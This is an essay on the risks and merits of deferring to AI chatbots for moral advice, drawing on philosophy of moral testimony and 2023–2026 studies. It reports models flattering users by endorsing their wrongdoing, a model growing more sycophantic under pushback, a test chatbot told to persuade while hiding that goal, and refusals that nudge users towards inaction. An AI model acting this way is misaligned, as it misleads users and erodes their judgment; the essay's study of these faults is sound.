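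The man with the ticket can check some of his advice too. He could ring his sister, for example, to check a claim that she will struggle to find other help by Saturday. But he can't look up whether a promise to her outweighs a cup final, and he couldn't if the advice came from a priest or a friend either. This difference from a calculator comes more from morality than from chatbots.

He might check the answer with a second chatbot, as he would check a sum with a second calculator, but their agreement is weak evidence if the two share the same faults. The Decoder reported in 2023 that researchers had found early commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed with one another, even on ambiguous moral questions. The researchers attributed this to the training all three companies had used to fit their models to human preferences.

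Consistency is the one thing a user can test without knowing the right answer. If a chatbot advises him both against going to a match and against staying away, at least one answer is wrong, whichever moral theory is true. Passing the test proves much less, because a chatbot that always told people to break their promises would also pass.

### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which their developers have since replaced. *Science* published the paper on 26 March and a correction in April; the figures below are from the March version.

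One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. In one example from The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins "unfortunate".

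The human comparison figure is 0% only because the researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned. A random person would side with some of the posters, so the 51% exaggerates the gap between a chatbot and a typical friend. Cheng and colleagues report that the result also held with other baselines, including judgments by paid online workers. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

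On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so 48% more. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps. If the 48% is one of those gaps, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of this approval. Some participants got replies that supported them, and others got replies saying they were in the wrong. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

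| Experiment | Participants | Effect of support on feeling "in the right" | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel; reply was warm or machine-like | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel; reply came from "a person" or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel from the participant's life, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The third experiment matters most because participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. The effects were smaller there, as one would expect when people already have firm views about who started the quarrel. Participants also wrote to the other person. Among those whose chatbot had criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had supported them.

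Because every reply either supported or criticised the participant, flattery may have made people more stubborn, criticism may have made them more contrite, or both. The experiments can't show how much each contributed to these gaps. The researchers didn't include a neutral reply for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that stays out of the argument may therefore still influence people.

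Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly changed how much the replies influenced people. In the second experiment, people trusted the AI less than the supposed human but were swayed about as much by it. Landes's team found the same pattern with the promised laptop.

Many participants apparently didn't realise that the chatbot was flattering them. They often described the supportive models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", trusted them more and were 13% more inclined to use them again. In the second experiment, support had a larger effect on people who considered the advisor more objective. This is some of the better evidence that perceived objectivity makes advice more influential. But participants judged the advisor after reading its reply, so the spillover effect could also explain this result. The finding also covers advice that people thought came from a human, so it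 isn't specific to trust in machines.

Evidence about newer models is thinner. ChatGPT-5.5 usually affirmed people's plans in Maier's charity experiment, but wanting to keep some of a lottery prize is hardly a fault it should have condemned. It is more worrying that Anthropic found Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back.

### Which kinds of neutrality survive

People don't give advice like calculators either. The man's friend wants company at the match, his sister wants help carrying her boxes, and a colleague may give one opinion on Monday and another on Friday. A chatbot might still be the most neutral advisor he has, even though it fails all four tests to some degree.

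The strongest reason to call the chatbot neutral is that it has nothing to gain from what he does on Saturday. People in a family quarrel may have nobody else to talk to who has no stake in it. But training on people's approval can bias a chatbot's reply much as affection would. If his sister described the same Saturday to it, it might well support her too, whereas a neutral judge would hear both of them and reach one verdict.

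Chatbots aren't fully consistent, but they are improving. In Lee's test, larger models did nothing both times less often than smaller ones from the same family, and models that reason before answering gave almost the same answer to the lever question every time. A chatbot also doesn't get tired or hungry. It could well become more consistent than most people within a few years, if it isn't already. It would then be neutral in the sense of giving everyone the same answer.

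A chatbot can also draw on more arguments than any of the man's friends. It can explain, at any hour, how a Kantian, a utilitarian and a care ethicist would judge a broken promise. But it may not bring up the arguments he needs. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so a chatbot could leave out his sister's side of the story even when it is able to describe it.

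The models in these studies favoured inaction, particular parties and the person typing, which contradicts the claims that a chatbot has no bias and no values. Some models have encouraged the belief that they have no values. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet occasionally declined to judge a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no "personal feelings" or "moral preferences". When the researchers asked again and told the model to pick one of the options, it did.

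## Whether deferring on moral questions is a mistake

A chatbot's faults are a reason to be careful with its moral advice, but they don't show that moral deference is a mistake in itself. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) separates the two questions by imagining an app that gives the right answer to any moral question, just as Google Maps gives the right directions. Nobody thinks less of a man for following a map to a restaurant, but Howell thinks there is something wrong with a man who looks up whether to push a stranger off a bridge, even if the app's answer is right.

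One of Howell's characters, Gary, wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own judgment. He suspects that if he studied ethics, he would make some subtle mistake and become very confident about it. So he looks up every moral question and follows the app's answers. Howell claims that Gary himself is worse than he would be if he had reached the same beliefs without deferring. He doesn't think that Gary's acts are wrong, or even that Gary should stop using the app. The philosophical debate is largely about what Gary lacks and how much it matters.

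### Pure and partial deference

Howell's definition of deference depends on why a person continues to hold a belief. Suppose the man with the football ticket accepts on Thursday that he should help his sister, only because his chatbot said so. If by Saturday he has thought about her situation and sees for himself why the promise matters, he is no longer deferring.

In pure deference, the advisor's verdict is the only basis for the belief. In partial deference it is one reason among several, as when a man already leans towards helping someone and a chatbot's answer makes him more confident. *Moral Testimony* (Fletcher 2016) points out that pure cases are rarer than they look. For example, someone might seem to defer purely when he asks his mother whether to lend money to a friend who is addicted to heroin, and accepts her answer that he shouldn't until the friend sorts his life out. But he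 probably knows that she shares his values, so he may mainly learn from her answer that she thinks the money would delay the friend's recovery, which is a factual matter.

Fletcher borrows a clearer case from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. A man who has thought carefully about the death penalty and finds it permissible then decides it is wrong solely because another person, with no more information than he has, says so.

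Howell also distinguishes three things people take from an advisor. The man might rely on his chatbot for a fact, such as how long it takes two people to empty a flat. He might tell it that he cares about both his sister and his friend, and ask which should come first this weekend. Or he might ask whether promises matter at all, and adopt whatever value it gives him. Howell finds the first unproblematic, the second somewhat troubling and the third the most troubling. He compares a priest who weighs a parishioner's own values, as the chatbot does in the second case, to "a sort of moral calculator", so his worry would remain even if the chatbot were a perfect calculator.

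### Knowing what to do without knowing why

The best-known objection to deference is that it gives people a correct answer without moral understanding. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why he should keep a promise can follow an explanation of it, give one in his own words and work out the verdict from the reasons, and he can do the same in similar cases. Someone who knows only that he should help his sister move won't know whether he still should if two flatmates offer to carry the boxes. He has to ask again because he doesn't know whether the verdict depended on her having nobody else.

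Hills also thinks that deference makes right actions less admirable. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and argued that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives the correct change because he was told it was right. He isn't selfish, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right either.

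The philosopher Paulina Sliwa disagrees, pointing out in *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) that advice can include reasons. A friend who says "don't do that, it's cruel" has said both that the act is wrong and why. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that some kinds of testimony can be a source of understanding. Hills mainly objects to relying on bare verdicts, so this reply narrows her objection more than it refutes it. The reply may not do much to defend deference to chatbots, even though they usually give reasons. In the experiments on deference, people often shifted their views about as much when the reasons were missing, which suggests that many readers don't get much from the reasons.

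A second reply is that refusing advice doesn't produce understanding. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short response to Hills, grants that understanding is valuable and that testimony gives people only knowledge, but points out that this makes testimony less than ideal, not bad. Sliwa gives the example of Sam, who sees a child drowning and can't decide whether to ruin his expensive suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Something was badly wrong with Sam before he picked up the phone, but given how poor his judgment is, he was right to call.

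David Enoch's *Moral Deference* turns this into a general argument. Other things equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to an expert who is more likely to be right can be admirable and even obligatory. Suppose a woman must decide whether to agree to stop her father's treatment, and she knows a hospital chaplain whose judgment in such cases is better than hers. If she ignores his judgment to work it out for herself, she accepts a greater risk of wronging her father for the sake of her own moral understanding.

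This seems to me the strongest argument for deference, because much of the harm from a moral mistake usually falls on other people. Hills can accept much of it. She compares people with poor moral judgment to people who can't drink in moderation. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her. In the same way, some people would do better to find a good advisor and do what the advisor says.

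Hills (2015), however, argues in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* that people can decline to take a moral view on trust without thinking the speaker is unreliable. They may think they should answer that sort of question themselves. That fairly describes how many people feel, but it doesn't explain why the woman's father should bear the extra risk.

### Acting from one's own character

Howell thinks Gary lacks more than understanding. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Once the app tells him that causing needless pain is bad, Urkel can derive and explain many further conclusions. Ursula has no theories and is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel understands more than Ursula, but he seems to lack something important that she has.

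Howell's explanation is that virtue connects a person's beliefs with her feelings, motives and intuitions. A generous woman believes she should give, wants to give and doesn't resent it afterwards. A belief taken on trust needn't come with any of these. Someone can accept from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still be bored by it. Likewise, the man might accept that he should help his sister and still resent her all Saturday.

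An isolated belief is also harder to correct. If the man doesn't know why the promise matters, he won't notice when the reason for keeping it conflicts with something else he believes. He may then insist on one promise and casually break another, and the people around him won't know what to expect.

Hills replies that this problem isn't unique to deference. A person can "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much about it. A belief taken on trust might also be the first step towards a better-connected one, if the man finds on Saturday that he likes being useful to his sister.

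Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and traces this to the emotions that usually go with moral judgments. People want a brother to care about his sister, not just about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Gary cares about doing the right thing but may not care about his sister. This explanation is still consistent with Enoch's claim that deference can be a duty, because the woman at the hospital may do right by her father while feeling uneasy about how she decided.

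In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen distinguishes between forming a moral belief by deference and continuing to hold it that way. Suppose a man's friend tells him how far arctic foxes range and that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. Twenty years later, he can reasonably still cite the friend on where the foxes live. If the friend's word is also still his only reason for thinking their extinction would be wrong, that is disappointing because, although her word is still evidence, he has had two decades to think about the question.

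This helps to explain why both sides have convincing examples. Defenders of deference tend to describe a single decision that someone has to make soon, while the troubling cases often involve people who never get round to thinking for themselves. With a chatbot, the first can easily lead to the second, because the chatbot is available for the next decision too.

### Finding someone who knows better

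All this assumes that people can find a reliable advisor. McGrath argues that finding one is especially hard in ethics. People can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but they can check an advisor's answers to controversial moral questions only by doing the moral reasoning themselves. In McGrath's words, which Sliwa quotes, "one lacks the relevant kind of independent access to the moral facts". According to Sliwa, McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) treats this as only part of the problem with deference.

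Sliwa replies that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer their own judgment to a friend's. Outside ethics, too, people believe witnesses even though they can test a witness's eyesight only by using somebody's eyes. People seeking moral advice need only someone who is likely to be right about the question in front of them, not an expert on morality in general.

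Sliwa deliberately uses ordinary examples. In one, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. Because they would save money if it were fair, they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. In another, a woman who can't always tell when her emails are rude relies on a friend who is better at noticing. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, where an experienced doctor notices things that a beginner misses.

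Hills would distinguish taking a verdict on trust from taking advice, which involves examining what the advisor says and deciding whether to accept it. But more examination doesn't always help. If the couple go over the friend's answer again at home, their self-interest could influence the result.

Sliwa attributes what is troubling in these cases to something other than deference itself, such as ignorance of obvious moral truths, controversy over the answer, or a wish to avoid responsibility. She imagines a woman who asks her mother to settle every hard moral decision so that she can blame her mother when it goes wrong. A chatbot would also serve this purpose well. Lewis (2020) argues that explanations of this kind can't account for all the troubling cases, even when combined. Gary may be a case they leave unexplained, since his motives are good and controversy needn't worry him if the app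 is always right. Sliwa could still say that his ignorance is what bothers people, and the dispute would then depend on intuitions about Gary.

Sliwa's two reasons for taking advice, impartiality and breadth of experience, don't apply equally well to chatbots. A chatbot has no stake in who pays for the wedding, but chatbots tend to support whoever is typing, so it may simply repeat the couple's own bias. Breadth of experience is the more promising reason, because a model has learned from a vast number of accounts of people giving and taking offence and may well be better than most people at spotting a rude email.

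### How reliable the advisor has to be

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the advisor's reliability. Suppose that the man gets yes-or-no moral questions right 70% of the time and his advisor gets them right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in two kinds of case:

- The advisor is right and the man is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The man is right and the advisor is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

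When the man and the advisor disagree, the advisor is right with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If the man wants to minimise his risk of doing wrong, he should follow the advisor. But if the advisor is right only half the time overall, the two probabilities are 0.15 and 0.35, and the advisor is right in only 30% of their disagreements.

In general, if the man is right with probability *u* and the advisor with probability *a*, the chance that the advisor is right when they disagree is

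*a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)].

This is more than one half only if *a* is greater than *u*. If the two are equally reliable, it is one half, and the man has no reason to switch. Davia and Palmira use a related idea in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* to explain why moral deference seems suspicious. They compare it to deferring to an equal, which would seem odd on any subject.

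The man doesn't know how often his chatbot is right. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or 50% of the time. On average it would then be right 65% of the time, and he would do better to trust his own judgment, which is right 70% of the time. He should defer only if he is more than two-thirds sure that the chatbot is right 80% of the time.

He might try to find out by asking it questions that he has already thought about, and counting how often it gives what he considers the right answer. The trouble is that he is marking its answers with his own judgment, which is wrong 30% of the time:

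| Advisor | Right overall | Agrees with the man | Right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judge | 80% | 62% | 63% |
| Equally good judge | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Flatterer who always takes his side | 70% | 100% | They never disagree |

On 50 questions, he would agree with the better judge about 31 times and with the coin about 25 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. He would agree with the flatterer all 50 times. If he chooses his advisor by how often they agree, he will choose the flatterer, which can never correct him. This is a serious problem with sycophantic chatbots, because the people who most need a second opinion will be the most impressed by a chatbot that repeats what they already think.

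McGrath's worry is therefore stronger in practice than Sliwa's reply suggests, at least for hard questions. The man can still gather other evidence by testing the advisor on questions where he is almost certain of the answer, rewording questions to see whether it contradicts itself, and asking people whose judgment he trusts. Howell notes that someone can establish an advisor's record on familiar questions and then defer on unfamiliar ones. This is reasonable with a wise friend but riskier with a chatbot, since a model's answers can be consistent on one version of the trolley problem and erratic on another.

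### Advisors built for the purpose

Some philosophers have proposed machines that would be better moral advisors than a general chatbot. The best-known proposal is the artificial moral advisor that Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described in 2018. They based it on the work of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who had analysed moral judgments in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would share the last three features, but it would also take account of the user's principles and values.

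For example, a woman who cares about animal welfare and factory workers could ask the system which winter coat to buy. It would apply her values to far more information about farms and factories than she could collect. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would enhance her autonomy. They have a point, since she chooses the values and would otherwise act on them with worse information.

But most people's values aren't precise enough for this. The woman may never have decided how much suffering to a goose would outweigh a week's unpaid overtime for a seamstress. Somebody has to supply that figure, and if the system does so without telling her, she is deferring on a moral question while believing she is only getting help with the facts. And if a user has cruel values, the system must either help him to be cruel or overrule him. If it overrules him, its advice rests partly on its designers'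 values.

Landes and colleagues argue that deferring to an LLM is particularly inappropriate because the model produces likely text without any commitment to truth. I find this less convincing than their other arguments. A thermometer has no commitment to truth either, but people rightly rely on one because it works. If a chatbot were known to give excellent moral advice, its lack of commitment to truth would matter much less. It also matters less to someone who is persuaded by the chatbot's reasons, because he is relying on his own judgment.

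Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral character depends on skills people develop through practice, and that technology could erode these skills much as machines had eroded those of craftsmen. Someone who consults a chatbot before every awkward conversation gets less practice at noticing that a friend is hurt and deciding what to say.

Many people can no longer do long division, and it rarely matters because they have calculators. Losing moral skill would be worse, since someone who has forgotten long division can still tell when she needs to divide. A chatbot can't help a man who doesn't notice that he has a moral problem, and it can't give him good advice if he leaves out an important fact. Howell says in a note that even Gary would need a sophisticated moral sense to know when to use the app. So people who lost their moral skills would depend more on the advisor and also get worse advice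 from it.

Vallor recognised that the same technology might instead improve people's skills. Sliwa's X-ray example supports this, because a trainee who asks a senior doctor about difficult images learns to read them. But the trainee looks at the image first and then finds out what she missed. A chatbot user who asks before thinking gets less of this benefit. The experiments on moral advice followed people for only about two weeks, which is much too short to show which effect is larger.

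Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai addressed the risk of lost skill in a 2025 paper on the design of artificial moral advisors. They argued that such systems will make people morally better only by inspiring them to act well, rather than telling them what to do as authorities.

### When millions ask the same advisor

So far the question has been whether one person should defer to one advisor. But a popular chatbot advises millions of people, so they could all adopt its errors.

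Suppose that 101 people face the same question, such as whether to report a colleague who has been falsifying his expenses. If each is right 70% of the time and they judge independently, about 30 will get it wrong, but the chance that a majority will is less than one in 10,000. If they all follow the same advisor, who is right 80% of the time, the expected number of mistakes falls to about 20, but there is a 20% chance that everyone is wrong. Following the advisor lowers each person's risk of error but makes the majority far more likely to be wrong. When that happens, there is no disagreement within the group to give anyone a reason to reconsider.

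Real people don't judge independently either, so the calculation exaggerates what would be lost. Whole societies accepted slavery, and asking other people in them would not have corrected the mistake. The developer of a single advisor can also correct a mistake for every user at once, whereas changing people's minds about slavery took generations of argument. But the developer could spread a new mistake just as quickly.

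Using several companies' chatbots would help only partly, since they share some errors. A chatbot may also share its users' errors, since it learned from text written by people like them. Suppose the advisor that is right 80% of the time is wrong only on questions that the man also gets wrong. When they agree, the answer is right 78% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent, so their agreement would reassure him more than it should.

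Deference could also make moral mistakes harder to correct. The people who turned opinion against slavery had to reject what most respectable authorities told them. Landes and colleagues cite the view that people who defer contribute less to their moral community. This matters more if future models learn from what today's users write. If enough users simply repeat a chatbot's verdicts, those models will have fewer independent opinions to learn from.

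So a society has reason to want many of its members to think for themselves, even if some of them would make fewer mistakes by deferring. This is a good argument for making a habit of thinking independently about questions people can discuss for years, such as whether to eat meat. It is much weaker for the woman at the hospital, who has to decide about her father tonight.

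## How models could present ethical guidance

A chatbot can give the same moral advice in several forms. It could tell the man with the football ticket to help his sister, set out what matters on each side, or ask how he would feel if she had broken a promise to him for a concert. If people tend to adopt any verdict that "seems good enough", developers could choose a form that makes users think harder. But a chatbot's advice is sometimes better than people's own judgment, so getting them to ignore it isn't an improvement in itself.

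Suppose that 100 people each face a different yes-or-no moral question, and 70 of them would answer correctly on their own. Each asks a chatbot whose errors are independent of theirs. The number who end up with the right answer depends on how reliable the chatbot is and what people do when it disagrees with them:

| When the chatbot disagrees, people… | Chatbot right 80% of the time | Chatbot right 50% of the time |
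|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 70 | 70 |
| Always follow it | 80 | 50 |
| Follow it half the time, whether or not it is right | 75 | 60 |
| Follow three-quarters of its good corrections and a quarter of its bad ones | 84.5 | 72.5 |

Compared with full deference, a presentation that halves the chatbot's influence helps people if the chatbot generally gives poor advice, but hurts them if its advice is generally good. A presentation that helps people tell good advice from bad is better in either case. Most experiments on presentation measure only how much people change their views, so they can't show whether a presentation improves people's judgment or just reduces the chatbot's influence.

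### Declining to answer

People can't defer to a chatbot that gives no answer. For *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, Jørgensen (2023) interviewed Andreas Ostermaier, one of the researchers behind the bridge experiments. Ostermaier said that regulation could require AI to give balanced answers and even to leave certain questions unanswered, but that a chatbot made perfectly safe might be "very boring and useless".

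Declining to answer isn't neutral either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Refusal has the same effect in many personal dilemmas. If a woman asks whether to report a colleague who falsifies his expenses and gets no answer, she probably won't report him. Since models already lean towards inaction, frequent refusals would push people further towards it.

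There is little evidence on what people do after a chatbot declines to answer a moral question. They might think it through or ring a friend, which would be good. They might also try other companies' chatbots until one gives them a verdict, and so end up deferring to the least cautious company.

### AI labels and disclosed instructions

Telling people that advice comes from an AI made little difference in most of the moral experiments and in studies of other topics. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. The messages raised support by about 10 points out of 100, and the label made no significant difference. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered labelled content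 less accurate, but the broader effects were limited.

Labels are easy to add, and people may want to know what they are talking to whether or not it changes their minds. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a fuller disclosure would have more effect. A week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

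Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent card and banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added, including one to conceal its goal. This group also argued back more and was more aware that someone had tried to persuade them.

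The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group recognised this, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

It is less clear why the fuller disclosure worked. All participants had read that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they already had some reason to expect persuasion. Perhaps learning that the chatbot was hiding its goal put them off. Most people would also be suspicious of a human who did that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which one mattered. If a developer disclosed only that it had trained its model to take promises seriously, the effect would probably be much smaller.

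The experiment also covered public policy rather than personal morality. Because the chatbot relied on evidence, halving its influence may have led people to discount good arguments along with bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this drawback, since governments could also use persuasive chatbots to inform people. They warn that such notices may have less effect as people get used to them.

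Disclosing a chatbot's instructions seems most useful when they assign it a viewpoint that its users don't know about. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a company building a product on OpenAI's models could instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know this. Someone asking that product whether a hiring decision was fair would have good reason to want to see that instruction.

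### Warnings about mistakes and bias

General warnings have not worked well. A warning that Greussing's team tested in Germany hardly changed perceived objectivity, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that only warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT clearly less persuasive. Such warnings of bias aren't a good model for moral advice, because they can lead people to reject a sound argument along with its source.

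ChatGPT already displays a general notice that users should check important facts. The notice helps with a claim about the law on verbal agreements, but not with a moral judgment.

A warning that describes a known fault and what to do about it could be more useful. For example, a chatbot might add that models tend to answer "no" to questions like this one, and suggest asking the question the other way round. The user could then check the advice instead of just trusting it less. This idea needs testing, and people would probably stop reading the warning if it appeared under every reply.

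### Reasons

Giving reasons for a recommendation can help people reject bad advice, even if it adds little to the influence of good advice. In the bridge and laptop experiments, adding reasonable-sounding arguments changed people's judgments little, so giving reasons seems a weak way to reduce deference. But absurd arguments, such as the one about fortune-telling squirrels, turned people against the recommendation.

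This benefit depends on the stated reasons being connected to the verdict. A model can write a plausible paragraph in favour of almost anything, and most readers who checked a weak argument for breaking a promise accepted it. Reading the reasons also takes time, though only a few seconds in a case like the laptop.

### Several positions

A chatbot can describe how people with different moral views would see a question instead of recommending an option. The user then has to decide which considerations matter most, because there is no single verdict to adopt. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports a preference for an opposing recommendation, which is weak evidence that people want this approach.

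How much a survey of positions reduces moral deference is still largely guesswork. A user could defer to the chatbot's choice of positions, for instance by assuming that any view it left out isn't worth considering. He could also pick whichever view justifies what he already wanted to do. And a survey may not help him if he has an hour to decide whether to tell his mother about her diagnosis.

Changing the form of ethical advice can also change its content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that changing how a model had to answer was the largest cause of reversed verdicts. The answer format sometimes determined whether the model blamed the person telling the story. A developer who switches from verdicts to surveys may therefore unintentionally change the moral outlook of the advice. Researchers comparing forms of advice need to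 write the replies in advance or check that the replies still favour the same option.

### Stating uncertainty

A chatbot that admits doubt might prompt users to rely more on their own judgment. In the best-known test, *"I'm Not Sure, But…"* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear," had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

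Developers should want this kind of result, because the accuracy gain seems to have come from people following fewer wrong answers. It may not carry over to moral advice. The researchers could mark a medical answer right or wrong and choose when the AI sounded unsure. Expressions of doubt would help in the same way with moral advice only if the model were less sure when it was more likely to be wrong, and that is hard to check.

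A chatbot could at least specify what is uncertain. It may be whether the man's sister can find other help, or how much a casual promise counts against a rare treat. He can settle the first question with a phone call, but not the second. If the chatbot only replies "this is a difficult question", he can't tell which one is the problem.

The system could also detect doubt by checking whether the model's answers are consistent. Before replying, it could put the question to the model in several wordings, such as "Should I go?" and "Should I stay away?", and tell the user if the answers conflicted. Running the model several times takes more computation, though replies to everyday dilemmas are short.

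Stating moral doubt as a number seems unwise. "I am 73% confident that you should help your sister" looks like the output of a calculation, so it could strengthen the belief that AI is a neutral calculator, when admitting doubt should weaken it.

### Asking for the user's view first

People who form a view before seeing advice can compare the two. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea and two others in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait for it. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away.

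People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, which is a problem for companies that want them to keep using the product. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard, so they may be least useful to the people who defer most readily.

Moral questions may be different. In Wolff's fourth experiment and the later studies by Landes and colleagues, people gave their own answer first and still moved towards the advice. The same happened in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a smaller bachelor's thesis study in which 108 people judged four moral dilemmas before and after getting advice. None of these studies compared people who answered first with people who didn't, so answering first may have reduced deference without eliminating it.

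Sycophancy is another difficulty. If the man tells the chatbot that he is inclined to go to the match, it may agree with him, which would only make him more confident. A simple remedy would be to let him type his view into a box that the model can't read until it has written its advice.

### Asking questions as Socrates did

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates usually questions people about their beliefs until they notice a problem, and rarely tells them what to think. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, proposes an AI that would work this way. Lara and Deckers object to systems that make moral decisions for people, and to systems like Giubilini and Savulescu's, which apply users' existing values and give them little reason to examine those values.

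Their assistant would supply relevant facts, ask what the user means by words such as "fair", point out gaps in his logic and test whether his conclusion fits his other moral beliefs. It would also remind him of common human biases and advise him on how to carry out a decision. In principle, this avoids most objections to deference. The user reaches the judgment through his own reasoning, so he should understand it and be able to apply it to the next case.

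*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) tested a small part of this. Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some received an AI's explanation of what was wrong with a statement, while others received a question that pointed to the gap in its reasoning. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed reasoning than people who got explanations or no help. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which statements were valid and could write questions that led towards the correct answer, whereas the right answer to a moral dilemma is often unclear.

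A question can also imply a moral judgment. "Would you want your uncle to find out that you sold it to a stranger?" is advice to keep the deal, and it may be more persuasive than a plain statement because the user feels he has reached the conclusion himself. Participants in the bridge experiment already mistook the advisor's view for their own, and leading questions could make this worse. A more neutral question would be "What do you know about your uncle's plans?"

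A chatbot's tone may matter less than one might fear. Oleksa compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one and with one that spoke as if it and the user were solving the problem together, as a Socratic assistant might. Neither style made people follow the advice more overall, but participants hardly noticed the differences in tone, so this was a weak test. In an exploratory analysis, people who were unsure of their first answer followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. With so small a sample, this could easily be chance. It would be worrying if it held up, because unsure people have the most reason to ask for advice.

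The main practical drawback of Socratic questioning is the effort it takes. A person who wants a quick opinion about a rude email won't enjoy answering a series of questions first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and now organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Models should still approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because the user would probably like to hear it.

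*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the part of the spec most relevant to moral advice, under which a model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help him reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would decide as a decision he has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

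The 2025 version went into more detail on contested questions. By default, the model was to represent significant viewpoints fairly, because its goal was "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Where there was no moral ambiguity, it was to answer plainly, without "false neutrality". In one example, the question was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the approved answer was yes. If asked whether it believed in affirmative action, the model could say that it had no opinions but could present several perspectives. If a user insisted that it pick a side, it could pretend to flip a coin.

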